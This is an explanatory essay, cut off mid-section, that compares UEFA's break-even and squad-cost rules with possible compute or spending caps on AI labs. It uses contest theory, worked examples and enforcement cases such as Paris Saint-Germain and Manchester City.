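# Can spending caps among rivals restrain an AI development race? The evidence from football's financial rules

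## Why rivals overspend, and what a spending cap is meant to change

A spending cap limits what each competitor may spend in a set period, and it binds all of them. European football clubs have had limits on their spending and losses since 2011, and Formula One teams now have a cap as well. Football's record shows which clubs kept to the limits, which got round them and what happened next. That record has recently become relevant to AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI models so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon gave their support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). The usual objection is that a company which slows down will lose ground to one that does not, which is also the worry of a football club that cuts its wage bill.

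### How a football club spends its money

UEFA governs European football and runs its leading club competition, the Champions League. A club must meet UEFA's conditions to get a licence to enter. These conditions bind only some clubs. When Peeters and Szymanski (2013) examined the rules in *Financial Fair Play in European football*, Europe had around 700 top-division clubs, but only 235 clubs were playing in UEFA competitions.

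Clubs play most of their matches in national leagues, such as England's 20-club Premier League, which may add their own financial rules. At the end of each season, the lowest clubs drop into the division below, and the highest qualify for UEFA's competitions, which pay prize money. A few places in the table can therefore greatly change a club's income.

That income comes from tickets, broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise. Players' wages are the largest cost. A club also pays a transfer fee to hire a player under contract elsewhere, and its accountants spread the fee over the years of the new contract, a practice called amortisation. A fee of €100 million on a five-year contract appears as a cost of €20 million a year. If the club sells the player after two years for €90 million, €60 million of the fee is still on its books, and it records the other €30 million as profit at once.

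When a club's costs exceed its income, the owner often pays the difference. Fans call the richest such owners "sugar daddies", and Peeters and Szymanski give Roman Abramovich, then at Chelsea, and Sheikh Mansour at Manchester City as examples. Other clubs, including Barcelona and Real Madrid, belong to their members. Owner funding is common in England. In the accountancy firm BDO's survey, *90% of professional football clubs expect to report financial losses for 2025*, nearly as many clubs expected to need shareholders' money as expected a loss.

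Higher revenue has not stopped clubs from losing money. Europe's top-division clubs took in €12.8 billion in 2010 and lost more than €1.5 billion, Graham Dunbar reported from UEFA's figures. By 2024 their income had more than doubled to €28.6 billion, and they still lost €1.1 billion before tax, according to UEFA's announcement *New report highlights record revenues and increasing investment into European football*. In the Premier League, the richest national league, pre-tax losses rose from £135 million to £948 million in a single season, 2024/25, according to Deloitte's *Annual Review of Football Finance*.

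### The contest model

Economists attribute clubs' losses to the nature of league competition. Over the ten years to 2012, differences in wage spending accounted for about 90% of the variation in English clubs' average league positions, according to The Open University's *Stefan Szymanski on the business of football*. This correlation overstates the effect of wages, because success also brings in the money that pays them. But clubs clearly believe that better-paid players win matches, and what matters is how much a club pays relative to its rivals. If every club doubles its wage bill, none gains an advantage over the others.

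The standard model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, and Dietl, Franck and colleagues (2012), in *Contest theory and its applications in sports*, set out how it applies to leagues. Take two rivals and a prize worth 100. Each spends what it likes, and neither gets its money back. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a rival that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* expects

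100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A rival gains by spending more as long as each extra unit adds more than one unit to its expected prize. This holds until its own spending, *x*, plus its opponent's, *y*, equals the square root of 100*y*. If the opponent spends 25, the total at that point is 50, so the best reply is also 25. Both rivals therefore settle at 25. Each wins half the time and expects a net gain of 25. Together they spend half the prize, yet their odds are the same as if each had spent 1.

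Overspending gets worse as the number of rivals grows, and with twenty equal rivals the same reasoning gives a total spend of 95 out of 100. It also gets worse when spending has more effect on the odds of winning. If the odds depend on the square of spending, two rivals spend 50 each, which uses up the full 100.

If both rivals are capped at 10, each still wins half the time and expects a net 40. Neither could reach this outcome alone, because the best reply to an opponent who spends 10 is to spend about 21.6. A rival who does this wins 68% of the time and expects a net of about 46.8, about 6.8 more than by complying. The opponent who keeps to the cap expects 21.6, less than with no cap. Dietl and colleagues call this a prisoners' dilemma because both sides prefer joint restraint, but each does better by breaking it.

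A large enough penalty can remove the incentive to cheat. If monitors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed about 13.5, twice the gain. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 67, which is more than the cheat expected to make in total. The temptation to cheat also depends on how tight the cap is.

| Cap on each rival | Each expects if both comply | Cheat's best spending | Cheat expects | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed if monitors catch half |
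|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 24.7 | 30.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 40 | 21.6 | 46.8 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 17.4 | 60.3 | 15.3 | 30.6 |

A loose cap needs little enforcement but achieves little. Halving the cap from 10 to 5 raises each compliant rival's expected payoff by 5, but it more than doubles the penalty needed to keep rivals compliant.

The model simplifies football in ways that matter. Better players draw larger crowds and television audiences, so spending on them is not pure waste. *Overinvestment in Team Sports Leagues* (Dietl, Franck and Lang, 2008) lets the league's income grow with the talent in it. When the winner takes everything and each club's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, each of two clubs spends two and a quarter times what would be best for the league, and a quarter of the league's possible surplus is lost. The right cap in a sport is therefore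 well above zero. Clubs also differ in how well they turn players into results, which *Transforming talent into performance* (Henriques Pereira and Lang, 2025) studies.

Clubs do not all raise their spending in step. A club whose owner puts in large sums while others cannot will climb, as Manchester City did on its way to the English title in 2012. Over decades, however, the order at the top has changed little. Peeters and Szymanski compared 1971–1991 with 1992–2012 in the five largest leagues. The three most successful clubs won 71% of the titles in the earlier period and 77% in the later one, while large amounts of money came into the game.

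### The same contest among AI labs

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the uses of compute into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so more for one means less for the others.

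Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for a hundred days, complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knows the number of chips, their speed and the running time can therefore estimate the size of a training run.

In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab's odds improve the earlier it reaches a given level of capability. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. If every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's odds would change, just as two clubs gain no advantage over each other when both raise wages. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the stakes of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the risk that its speed adds.

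In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. The racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The model shows how large a gap between private and joint interest those assumptions imply.

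Shared danger can also encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the risk from getting ahead of that knowledge is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Football has no counterpart, because one club's overspending does not threaten to destroy the whole league.

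Football also differs from Gan's contest in who loses from the excess. A club's excess spending mostly goes to players, so a cap that saves clubs money takes it from players. In Gan's contest, most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the prize, and the labs do not count those people's losses even when they coordinate.

### What a cap needs

The worked example assumes that the capped quantity can be measured, that someone monitors it, that the penalty for cheating exceeds the gain, and that no member would do better by leaving. These conditions are hard to meet in practice.

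Measuring whether a club has kept to a financial limit takes more than the accounts it already publishes. UEFA's break-even rule, the first of its limits on losses, had to define "relevant" income and spending item by item. Peeters and Szymanski point out that a club could report a profit and fail the test, or report a loss and pass. As a result, clubs compete over how relevant income and spending are defined.

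Spending caps need monitors who have no reason to overlook violations. National associations grant the licences for UEFA's competitions, but a successful club brings its country prestige, so UEFA set up its own panel to check their decisions. With AI labs, the difficulty is timing, because a lab can use a model internally long before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag lets a lab build a larger lead before its rivals react, and makes restraint harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI agreements between countries, suggests that false findings and private monitoring could make agreement harder, while repeated renewal could make it easier. The two-rival example above leaves out the future, but clubs meet again every season, so a club that cheats may lose more later than it gains now.

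UEFA's penalties range from a warning through fines and points deductions to exclusion and the loss of a title (UEFA, *Financial fair play*, 2015). These are ample on paper, but a club is deterred by the penalty it expects. Peeters and Szymanski found that UEFA had excluded 37 clubs in a decade for failing other licensing conditions. A quarter of those cases involved clubs from Kazakhstan, and only two involved clubs from the five largest leagues. Excluding a famous club also hurts UEFA, because it makes the competition less attractive to viewers.

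A sports league's great advantage is that its members cannot easily leave. A championship has value because it is the only one, and Dietl and colleagues observe that a single owner who dislikes the terms can do little except sell the team. Owners have more power as a group. Formula One teams once threatened to start their own series, and Peeters and Szymanski warned that clubs might form a rival competition if UEFA excluded too many of them. An AI lab can leave an agreement far more easily, because it does not need opponents to have something to sell, so it can drop a pledge and keep its customers. Gan calculates that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because the others slow down only partly in response.

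### Kinds of cap

An equal cap sets the same spending limit for every competitor. The salary caps of North American sports leagues are broadly of this type, and the leagues defend them as a way to keep the competition close. A cap tied to income lets each competitor spend in proportion to what it earns. Suppose one club earns 100 and another 25. In the contest model, an equal cap of 10 gives them even chances. A cap at 20% of income lets them spend 20 and 5, so the richer club wins four times out of five, and an ambitious owner cannot change that.

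UEFA ties its limits to clubs' income, and Peeters and Szymanski objected to this. They simulated the break-even rule on clubs in England, France, Italy and Spain, and concluded that it could cut the ratio of wages to income by up to 15% while strengthening the established top clubs. UEFA replied to such criticism that gaps in wealth between clubs predate its rules, and that it had set the permitted losses in euros, not percentages, to go easier on smaller clubs. *Financial Restrictions and Competitive Balance in Sports Leagues*, a game-theoretic paper, finds instead that restrictions reduce debt and make the competition more even when clubs choose how much to borrow. Peeters and Szymanski's warning carries more weight because they worked from real clubs' accounts, though they wrote before the rule had taken full effect.

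An equal cap can also raise total spending. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, analyse a contest in which the highest spender always wins and the rivals value the prize differently. Suppose one values it at 100 and the other at 60. Without a cap, their expected spending totals 48, because the weaker rival often gives up. With a cap of 28, the stronger rival can no longer deter the weaker one, so both spend the full 28 and the total rises to 56. Only a cap below 24 would bring the total under 48. Che and Gale add that limits on research spending could likewise raise the total and bring an innovation forward. Football results depend too much on luck for this to be the usual case there. A race among AI labs in which the first to finish takes nearly everything would come closer to the model.

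A cap can limit either money or a physical input. A cap on money leaves each competitor free to choose how to spend it, but money is easy to relabel. For example, a company linked to a club's owner can pay far too much for a sponsorship, disguising a gift as income. UEFA therefore counts only the sponsorship's fair market value, the price that two unconnected parties would have agreed. A cap on a physical input, such as hours of testing in Formula One, limits something that an inspector can count. A compute cap is of this second kind, because it limits the compute that a lab may use for a training run, or the chips that anyone may hold in one place.

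Physical caps have their own weakness, because limiting an input doesn't slow progress in proportion. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. If so, a cap meant to halve the pace has to remove three quarters of the research compute. Enforcing it also requires distinguishing research from customer service, which runs on the same chips.

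UEFA chose its kind of cap mainly to stop clubs from going insolvent, which has little to do with slowing anyone down. Its stated objectives include protecting creditors and the long-term viability of the game. In its *Club Licensing Benchmarking Report* (2010), UEFA also warned that clubs that lived within their means were finding it ever harder to compete. The press material that accompanied the rules presented them as a response to a request from the "football family".

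Peeters and Szymanski doubted that insolvency could explain the rules. Of the 74 clubs in the top divisions of England, France, Italy and Spain in 1949/50, all but three were still playing professionally in 2012/13, many of them after one or more financial crises. Bankruptcies happened mostly in the lower divisions, where UEFA's rules did not apply, and UEFA acknowledged that the risk was much higher there. Economists also disagree about why clubs fail. Szymanski (2012), in *Insolvency in English professional football*, considered two competing explanations, owners' overambition and bad luck, and a spending limit addresses bad luck only indirectly. Even so, the official purpose of preventing insolvency shaped the rules' design. A rule against insolvency has to keep a club's costs in line with its income, and it can do that while total spending keeps rising with the game's income.

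## UEFA's break-even rule and the squad-cost rule that replaced it

UEFA agreed on a break-even rule in 2009, after the global financial crisis, according to TSN's *Chelsea avoids big UEFA fine for financial breaches*. Its executive committee adopted the full text in May 2010. Some of the biggest spenders wanted the rule. Michel Platini, then UEFA's president, said in 2009 that club owners, including Chelsea's Roman Abramovich, had asked him to act. Abramovich was covering losses to keep up with rivals whose owners did the same, and the contest model suggests he wanted a common limit because it would let all of them pay less. He may also have wanted it because, with Chelsea already at the top, a limit would make it harder for the next rich owner to follow.

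Clubs had time to adapt, which they needed because player contracts run for years. UEFA applied the break-even rule only to accounts for years ending in 2012 or later, and first judged clubs on it in the 2013/14 season.

### What the test counted

The break-even test covered clubs that had qualified for UEFA's competitions, except those with income and costs below €5 million a year. Each club started from its ordinary accounts and removed certain items.

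A club could count income from tickets, broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise, as well as profit on player sales. It could not count gifts from its owner or paper gains from revaluing its assets. If a company linked to the owner sponsored the club, only the fair market value of the deal counted. Profit from selling a stadium counted only if the club was replacing the stadium, and then only in part.

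The break-even rule counted wages, running costs, amortisation, interest and dividends as costs. UEFA left out tax, the depreciation of buildings, interest on construction loans, community work and youth development, because it wanted owners to keep investing in a club's future. Spending on women's football was not exempt under the 2010 rules, though clubs can deduct it today.

The youth exemption had narrow limits. A club could leave out the wages of a 17-year-old player but not those of an 18-year-old. It could leave out the salary of a full-time academy coach but not that of a coach who also worked with the first team. Scouting costs and fees for signing young players counted in full. A club that could not separate its youth spending from the rest got no exemption.

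Suppose the test applied to Northport, an invented club whose owner also controls its shirt sponsor. The sponsor pays €20 million a year for a deal that would have cost an unconnected company €12 million, and the owner gives the club another €15 million.

| Northport in 2015, € million | In the accounts | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 30 | 30 |
| Broadcasting | 60 | 60 |
| Sponsorship | 45 | 37 |
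| Merchandise and other sales | 15 | 15 |
| Profit on player sales | 10 | 10 |
| Gift from the owner | 15 | 0 |
| **Total income** | **175** | **152** |
| Wages | 115 | 115 |
| Amortisation of transfer fees | 35 | 35 |
| Other running costs | 25 | 25 |
| Interest, of which 2 on a stadium loan | 5 | 3 |
| Depreciation of the stadium | 8 | 0 |
| Academy and community work | 7 | 0 |
| **Total costs** | **195** | **178** |
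| **Result** | **−20** | **−26** |

Northport's accounts show a loss of €20 million, but its deficit under the break-even test is €26 million. Excluding the owner's money adds €23 million to the loss, and the exemptions subtract only €17 million.

UEFA added up a club's results over three years. Suppose Northport follows its 2015 deficit of 26 with a deficit of 16 in 2016 and a surplus of 2 in 2017. Its total deficit is 40, and UEFA's limit in the 2017/18 season was 30. But a club over the limit could draw on surpluses from the two years before the period. If Northport had a combined surplus of 12 in 2013 and 2014, its deficit falls to 28 and it can pass.

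Northport can pass only with its owner's money. Every club could run a deficit of €5 million over the three years. Owners or linked companies had to cover anything above that with money the club would never have to repay, and a promise to pay did not count. Northport therefore needs €23 million of such money. The gift of €15 million counts, and so does the €8 million that the sponsor paid above fair market value in 2015, so the owner has already put in enough.

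The permitted deficit was €45 million in the first two seasons and €30 million in the next three. UEFA had said it would then lower the limit, but the rewritten 2018 regulations kept it at €30 million.

### Who checks the clubs

An independent auditor examines each club's accounts before the club files them with its national association. Under the 2010 rules, the association checked that the break-even figures matched those accounts and sent the file to UEFA. An audit is good evidence of what a club paid and received, but much weaker evidence of why the money changed hands. The club estimated what a sponsorship from its owner's company was worth on the open market, so UEFA had to find grounds for disputing the estimate. Its disputes with Paris Saint-Germain and Manchester City centred on sponsorship of this kind.

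UEFA examined some clubs more closely than others. At first, a club with surpluses in the two earlier years and no warning signs did not have to submit break-even figures for the latest year. The warning signs included overdue payments to players or other clubs and an auditor's doubts about the club's survival. A club that showed any of the signs also had to submit a forecast for the following year. In 2018 UEFA added two more signs, heavy debt and net spending of more than €100 million in a single transfer window.

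The panel that first examined the files could only refer cases to UEFA's disciplinary bodies, not impose penalties itself. In March 2012 UEFA's congress replaced it with the Club Financial Control Body, which UEFA said at the time could impose penalties directly. The new body has a First Chamber, which decides cases, and an Appeals Chamber. A club that loses before both can go only to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), according to UEFA's *Club Financial Control Body*. The two chambers are independent of each other, but their members need the approval of UEFA's executive committee, which also has an interest in keeping famous clubs in the competition.

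Most large clubs that break the rule on losses reach a settlement. They accept a fine, limits on registering new players for European matches and yearly targets, and they get two to four years to comply. They pay part of the fine at once and the rest only if they miss the targets. Exclusion from competition is usually conditional as well. The Turkish club İstanbul Başakşehir faced a conditional exclusion until it met the earnings rule in 2024/25, according to UEFA's *CFCB First Chamber finalises the assessment of the financial sustainability requirements*. Dinamo Batumi of Georgia lost its place for overdue payments, according to UEFA's *CFCB concludes monitoring of overdue payables for 2025/26*. In earlier cases too, exclusion fell mostly on clubs from smaller leagues.

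### Did clubs' finances improve?

According to UEFA, Europe's top-division clubs had losses equal to about 12% of their income in 2010 and about 4% in 2024. This large improvement is what a rule against insolvency should produce. But spending did not slow down. Total costs, calculated by adding losses to income, rose from a little over €14 billion in 2010 to nearly €30 billion in 2024, before allowing for inflation.

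It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rule. A new television contract raises a club's income at once, while wages catch up only as players renew their contracts, so losses can shrink for a few years without any rule. The contest model predicts that the extra money eventually goes to players. If losses stayed low well after a jump in broadcasting income, that would be some evidence for the rule. In the latest figures from England, Premier League losses rose sevenfold in 2024/25, which is some evidence against it.

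Clubs under the rule cannot be cleanly compared with similar clubs outside it. Many clubs that had not qualified for Europe hoped to, so they had reason to comply early. Some national leagues adopted their own limits. And if the clubs under the rule bid less for players, wages should fall at other clubs too.

Peeters and Szymanski avoided the problem by simulating the rule on clubs' accounts, so the rule alone explains the difference between their results with and without it. Their estimate is still a prediction, and it can't account for every new sponsor or accounting method that clubs will find once the rule limits their spending.

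The settlements give more direct evidence, though only ten clubs were under one in 2024/25. Eight of them met their targets for that year. A year later seven of the ten, including Paris Saint-Germain, Inter and AC Milan, had met their final targets and left the regime, according to UEFA's *Update on clubs under a settlement agreement in 2025/26*. Roma went slightly over its target in both years and paid a fine each time. Marseille missed its final target. Most of the ten therefore came back within the limit, but some might have done so anyway, since success also raises income, and Paris won the Champions League in 2025.

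### Does the rule protect rich clubs?

The most common complaint is that a cap tied to income locks in the order of the clubs. Suppose one club earns 200 and another 100, and both spend 70% of their income on players. They spend 140 and 70, and in the contest model the richer club wins two times in three. To match the richer club, the poorer one would have to spend 140, which is 40 more than it earns.

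The break-even rule let the poorer club's owner fund a small deficit of up to 30 over three years, or 10 a year. If all of that goes to players, the club spends 80 and wins 36% of the time instead of 33%.

The gap between the two clubs can also grow. If they share 60 in prize money in proportion to their chances of winning, the chances above give them 40 and 20. Their incomes become 240 and 120, and the ratio stays at two to one. If the odds instead depend on the square of spending, the richer club wins four times in five and takes 48 of the 60. The incomes become 248 and 112, so the next season's caps are further apart and the richer club's chance of winning rises to 83%.

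Egon Franck, an economist who has applied contest theory to sports leagues, argues that the break-even rule cures a soft budget constraint. A business has a soft budget constraint when its managers expect someone else to cover its losses. A club in that position will bid more than a player is worth to it. This raises the price of players for everyone, so clubs that live on their own income must overspend too or fall behind. The rule still allows owners to invest in stadiums and academies, which raise a club's income later.

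In the example, a new stadium that brings the poorer club another 20 a year lets it spend 84, which raises its chance of winning to 37.5%. That is slightly better than the owner can do with the permitted deficit, but a stadium takes years to build, and the richer club can build one too. Franck's argument works better as a reason for limiting owners' gifts than as an answer to the complaint that the rules fix the clubs' order. He is also not neutral, because he sits on the First Chamber, which enforces the rules.

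Results do not fully support the complaint. Manchester City and Paris Saint-Germain, both with rich Gulf backers, paid the heaviest fines in the first round of monitoring in 2014, TSN reports. City won its first Champions League in 2023 and Paris won its first in 2025. The rule did not keep them out of the top group, but both had joined it before the rule took full effect, so they are weak evidence on whether a club could make the same climb now.

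### The 2022 rules

In 2022, UEFA replaced the break-even rule with requirements on overdue payments, losses and squad costs. The Spanish football federation (RFEF) sent the current text to Spanish clubs with its *Circular Nº 76* (2026).

The football earnings rule is a looser form of the break-even test. It still covers three years, and a club may still lose €5 million over that period without help from its owner. With the owner's help, the limit is €60 million, double the old one. A club in good financial health may lose up to €10 million more for each of the three years, for a maximum of €90 million.

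In other ways, the new test is stricter. Clubs used to leave youth and community spending out of the calculation. Now they can deduct it only if they have enough equity or owners' money to cover it, beyond what they need to raise the limit on losses. UEFA also checks deals with any company against fair market value, because a sponsor with no formal link to the owner may still be doing the owner a favour.

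The squad-cost rule limits a club's spending on players and coaches to 70% of its income. UEFA phased it in, with a limit of 90% in 2023/24, 80% in 2024/25 and 70% from 2025/26. Spending here means wages, amortisation, agents' fees and the net cost of loans. Income means operating revenue plus profit on player sales, averaged over three years so that one big sale doesn't lift the limit for a single season.

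The squad-cost rule does not count owners' money as income, which removes most of the room the break-even rule had left for owner-funded spending. An owner can still cover a club's losses, but cannot use gifts to pay for a more expensive squad than the club's income allows. The poorer club in the example is back at 70 and one win in three.

Northport would break this rule. Suppose €90 million of its €115 million in wages goes to players and coaches. Amortisation of €35 million and agents' fees of €5 million, which are included in its running costs, bring its squad costs to €130 million. If its usual profit on player sales is €10 million, its income under the rule is €152 million, and squad costs are 85.5% of that. The 70% limit would allow €106.4 million, so Northport would be €23.6 million over.

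UEFA sets the fine as a share of that excess. The share rises with the size of the breach and with the number of breaches in the last four seasons.

| Points above the limit | First breach | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 10–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
| 10 to 20 | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% | |
| 20 to 30 | 50–75% | 75–100% | | |
| Over 30 | 75–100% | | | |

Northport is 15.5 points over. For a first breach it would pay between €5.9 million and €11.8 million. If it did the same the next season, the fine would be between €11.8 million and €17.7 million, and the breach would count as "significant", which brings further penalties such as limits on registering new players. A first breach counts as significant only if the club is more than 20 points over.

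UEFA can easily collect the fine by deducting it from the prize money it owes the club. A group of AI labs would have no prize money to deduct fines from, so they would need to pay into a fund in advance.

### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The First Chamber announced its first decisions under the earnings rule on 4 July 2025 (Football Legal, *Latest UEFA CFCB Decisions (June-July 2025)*, 2025). It acted against 12 clubs, including those with late or incomplete filings. On 30 June 2026 it penalised 14 clubs, some for the second time (Libertad Digital, *La UEFA multa a 14 clubes, entre ellos Juventus y Chelsea*, 2026). The fullest account of the 2026 round is Stadium Astro's *Juve, Newcastle, Villa and Chelsea fined by UEFA for breaching financial rules*. Seven clubs settled over the earnings rule in the two rounds.

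| Club | Year | Length of settlement | Total fine | Payable at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | 2025 | 4 years | €80m | €20m |
| Barcelona | 2025 | 2 years | €60m | €15m |
| Lyon | 2025 | 4 years | €50m | €12.5m |
| Aston Villa | 2025 | 3 years | €20m | €5m |
| Hajduk Split | 2025 | 3 years | €1.2m | €0.3m |
| Juventus | 2026 | 3 years | €20m | €6m |
| Newcastle | 2026 | 3 years | €10m | €3m |

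The amounts in the headlines were totals, of which the clubs paid a quarter immediately in 2025 and 30% in 2026. The threat of having to pay the rest will have an effect only if clubs believe that UEFA will carry it out, and most of these settlements still have years to run. In the 2025 round, UEFA also made clubs exclude profits from selling assets, swapping players and transferring players between linked clubs.

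More clubs broke the squad-cost limit as it came down. Four broke the 80% limit on their 2024 figures, and each paid its fine in full, from €0.4 million for Panathinaikos to €11 million for Chelsea. Beşiktaş appealed against its €0.9 million fine and lost, according to UEFA's *CFCB Appeals Chamber decision on Beşiktaş JK announced*. At least 13 clubs broke the 70% limit on their 2025 figures. UEFA fined nine of them in the June round, and fined Marseille and Roma at the same time as it decided on their settlements. Bologna and Napoli paid nothing, because UEFA set their football profits against the breach.

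Aston Villa's case gives an idea of what overspending costs. UEFA fined the club €22.5 million in 2026 for a significant second breach. Villa's ratio had improved from between 80% and 90% the year before, but a significant second breach normally means the ratio is still above 80%. If UEFA followed its own scale, the fine was 50% to 75% of the excess, so the excess was between €30 million and €45 million. Villa has to pay only €7.5 million now, or 17 to 25 cents for each euro over the limit. It owes the other €15 million only if it fails to keep improving. fcbusiness' *Premier League Clubs Hit With UEFA Fines* reports that UEFA's chamber gave the club credit for its improvement.

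Villa also won the Europa League that season and qualified for the Champions League. UEFA ruled on its 2025 spending after the season ended, and Villa kept the title. The club does face limits on registering new players in 2026/27, which may hurt it more than the financial penalty. Strasbourg, which has the same owner as Chelsea, fared worse. It must pay €13 million at once, and TSN estimates that its run to the semi-finals of the Conference League, UEFA's third competition, probably earned it about €15 million.

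A fine that grows with the excess works much like a tax. A club will spend another euro on wages if it expects to earn back more than the euro plus the fine. UEFA can tolerate that. In an AI race, where one lab's speed can endanger everyone, it would be a serious gap, because a lab with willing investors could treat a fine at Villa's rate as an ordinary cost. A cap on labs would have to rely mainly on the threat of exclusion, which UEFA has been reluctant to use against large clubs.

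Marseille is the current test of that threat. The club failed the earnings rule at the end of its settlement and also broke the squad-cost limit. UEFA fined it €10 million in total and excluded it from the next European competition for which it qualifies in the following three seasons, unless it meets its target in 2026/27. The chamber was lenient partly because French clubs' television income had collapsed. Any cap tied to income is vulnerable to such a collapse, because the limit falls with income while players' contracts stay the same. A club can then break the rule without signing anyone.

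## Paris Saint-Germain and Manchester City: sponsorship money from the owner's side

A cap tied to income gives a rich owner a reason to disguise gifts as income. Under UEFA's break-even test, a gift of €20 million could at most help cover a small permitted deficit, while sponsorship of €20 million a year let the club spend another €20 million a year. Under the later squad-cost rule, the same sponsorship lets a club spend €14 million more a year on players and coaches. Owners this rich usually control other companies, or have ties to relatives or governments that do, so they can easily find a sponsor.

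An owner can put extra money into a club through sponsorship in two ways. In an overpriced contract, a company on the owner's side buys advertising from the club and pays the whole fee itself, but the fee is too high. With a disguised payer, the company named in the contract pays only part of the fee and the owner secretly supplies the rest. UEFA dealt with an overpriced contract at Paris Saint-Germain. At Manchester City, an independent commission that decides disciplinary cases under Premier League rules found in 2026 that the club had used disguised payers for nine seasons. The club is appealing.

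An unconnected sponsor would pay €12 million a year to appear on the shirt of Northport, the invented club from earlier. Northport's owner wants the club to receive €20 million a year.

| How the money reaches Northport, € million | Sponsor pays | Owner pays directly | Income in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Overpriced contract with the owner's company | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Disguised payer, while nobody knows | 5 | 15 | 20 |
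| Disguised payer, after discovery | 5 | 15 | 5 |

In the third row, the sponsor looks independent, so nobody questions the price. A cautious owner could also set the price at a fair €12 million, have the sponsor pay €3 million, and cover the other €9 million. Even a perfect valuation would not reveal this, because it covers the price of the contract, not the source of the sponsor's money.

### How the fair market value test works

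The regulator first decides whether the sponsor is linked to the owner. It then estimates the contract's fair market value and counts only that amount as income. The club keeps all the cash, so the only consequence of overpaying is that the excess doesn't count as income.

The link between sponsor and owner used to matter a great deal, because UEFA's early rules adjusted only contracts with a "related party", a company that the owner controlled or strongly influenced. A state airline could count as unrelated to a club owned by a member of the ruling family, even if the two were close in everyday terms. UEFA's 2022 rules closed that gap. The Premier League introduced its own rules on associated parties in December 2021, according to *Manchester City v the Premier League*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. All the seasons in the City case came before then, and City has challenged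 the rules in separate proceedings.

A sponsorship's market price is easiest to estimate when many clubs sell the same thing. Dozens of clubs sell the front of their shirts, so an expert can compare what clubs with similar audiences receive. Even then, the estimate is a range. If comparable shirt sponsorships sell for between €9 million and €15 million, an owner can pay €15 million and an expert can defend it, though the middle of the range is €12 million. An owner who arranges ten smaller contracts, each €1 million above the middle of its range, adds €10 million a year without breaking any rule. When no other club has sold anything similar, the range can be so wide that the result of the test depends almost entirely on which expert is chosen.

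### Paris and the Qatar Tourism Authority

Qatar Sports Investments, a company backed by the Qatari state, bought Paris Saint-Germain in 2011. The next year the club signed a contract worth up to €200 million a year with the Qatar Tourism Authority, the state body that promoted the country to visitors. The contract did not put the authority's name on the front of the shirt or on the stadium. The club presented it as a new kind of sponsorship, in which a country pays to associate its image with a famous team. Manchester City's main contract, with the airline Etihad, was worth less than half that, £67.5 million a year according to IBTimes UK's *Manchester City sponsorship is covered by the Abu Dhabi government*.

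The Qatari state stood behind both the club and the sponsor, so the link was clear and UEFA only had to decide what the deal was worth. According to leaked documents that Der Spiegel and Mediapart published in 2018, two marketing firms gave UEFA estimates. Octagon valued the deal at under €3 million a year and Repucom at about €123 million. The gap probably comes from different ideas of what Qatar was buying. Advertising space that few people see is worth little, but an association with a team full of stars may be worth a lot to a small country. Nobody had sold such an association on these terms before, so there was no market price for comparison.

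UEFA and the club settled in May 2014. UEFA counted about €100 million a year from the sponsorship contract, half of the contract's highest price and much nearer to Repucom's estimate than to Octagon's. Paris accepted a fine of €60 million, of which €40 million was conditional, and limits on its wages, transfer spending and Champions League squad size. Using Octagon's figure would have cut the club's income by roughly another €290 million over three years, more than six times the deficit that UEFA then permitted. It is hard to see how any settlement could have covered that gap unless the club sold much of its team.

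The question of value came up again in 2017, when Paris paid Barcelona a world-record €222 million for the forward Neymar. UEFA opened a new investigation, and its chief investigator closed the case in June 2018. The New York Times later reported that the investigators had relied on valuations from Nielsen, which the club had hired, rather than far lower ones from Octagon, which UEFA had hired. UEFA's adjudicatory chamber reviewed the decision and sent the case back for more work in September 2018.

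Paris appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and won in March 2019 on a point of procedure. UEFA's rules allowed ten days for the review. The adjudicatory chamber started in time but took about three months to finish, and CAS held that the deadline applied to the final decision. The June decision to close the case therefore stood, and CAS never ruled on what the contracts were worth.

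Deadlines are short because a club needs to know before a season starts whether it can play in Europe, and because a regulator that can reopen a closed case at any time has too much power over its members. But ten days is very little time to judge whether a sponsorship is worth €3 million or €100 million, and in this case the deadline kept the experts' disagreement from reaching a judge.

### The leaked emails and the ban on Manchester City

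Sheikh Mansour, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, bought Manchester City in 2008 through Abu Dhabi United Group (ADUG), his investment company. Etihad, the emirate's state airline, agreed its first sponsorship contract with the club on 20 May 2009, according to the legal analysis *MCFC v UEFA*. Etisalat, a telecommunications company from the United Arab Emirates, also became a sponsor.

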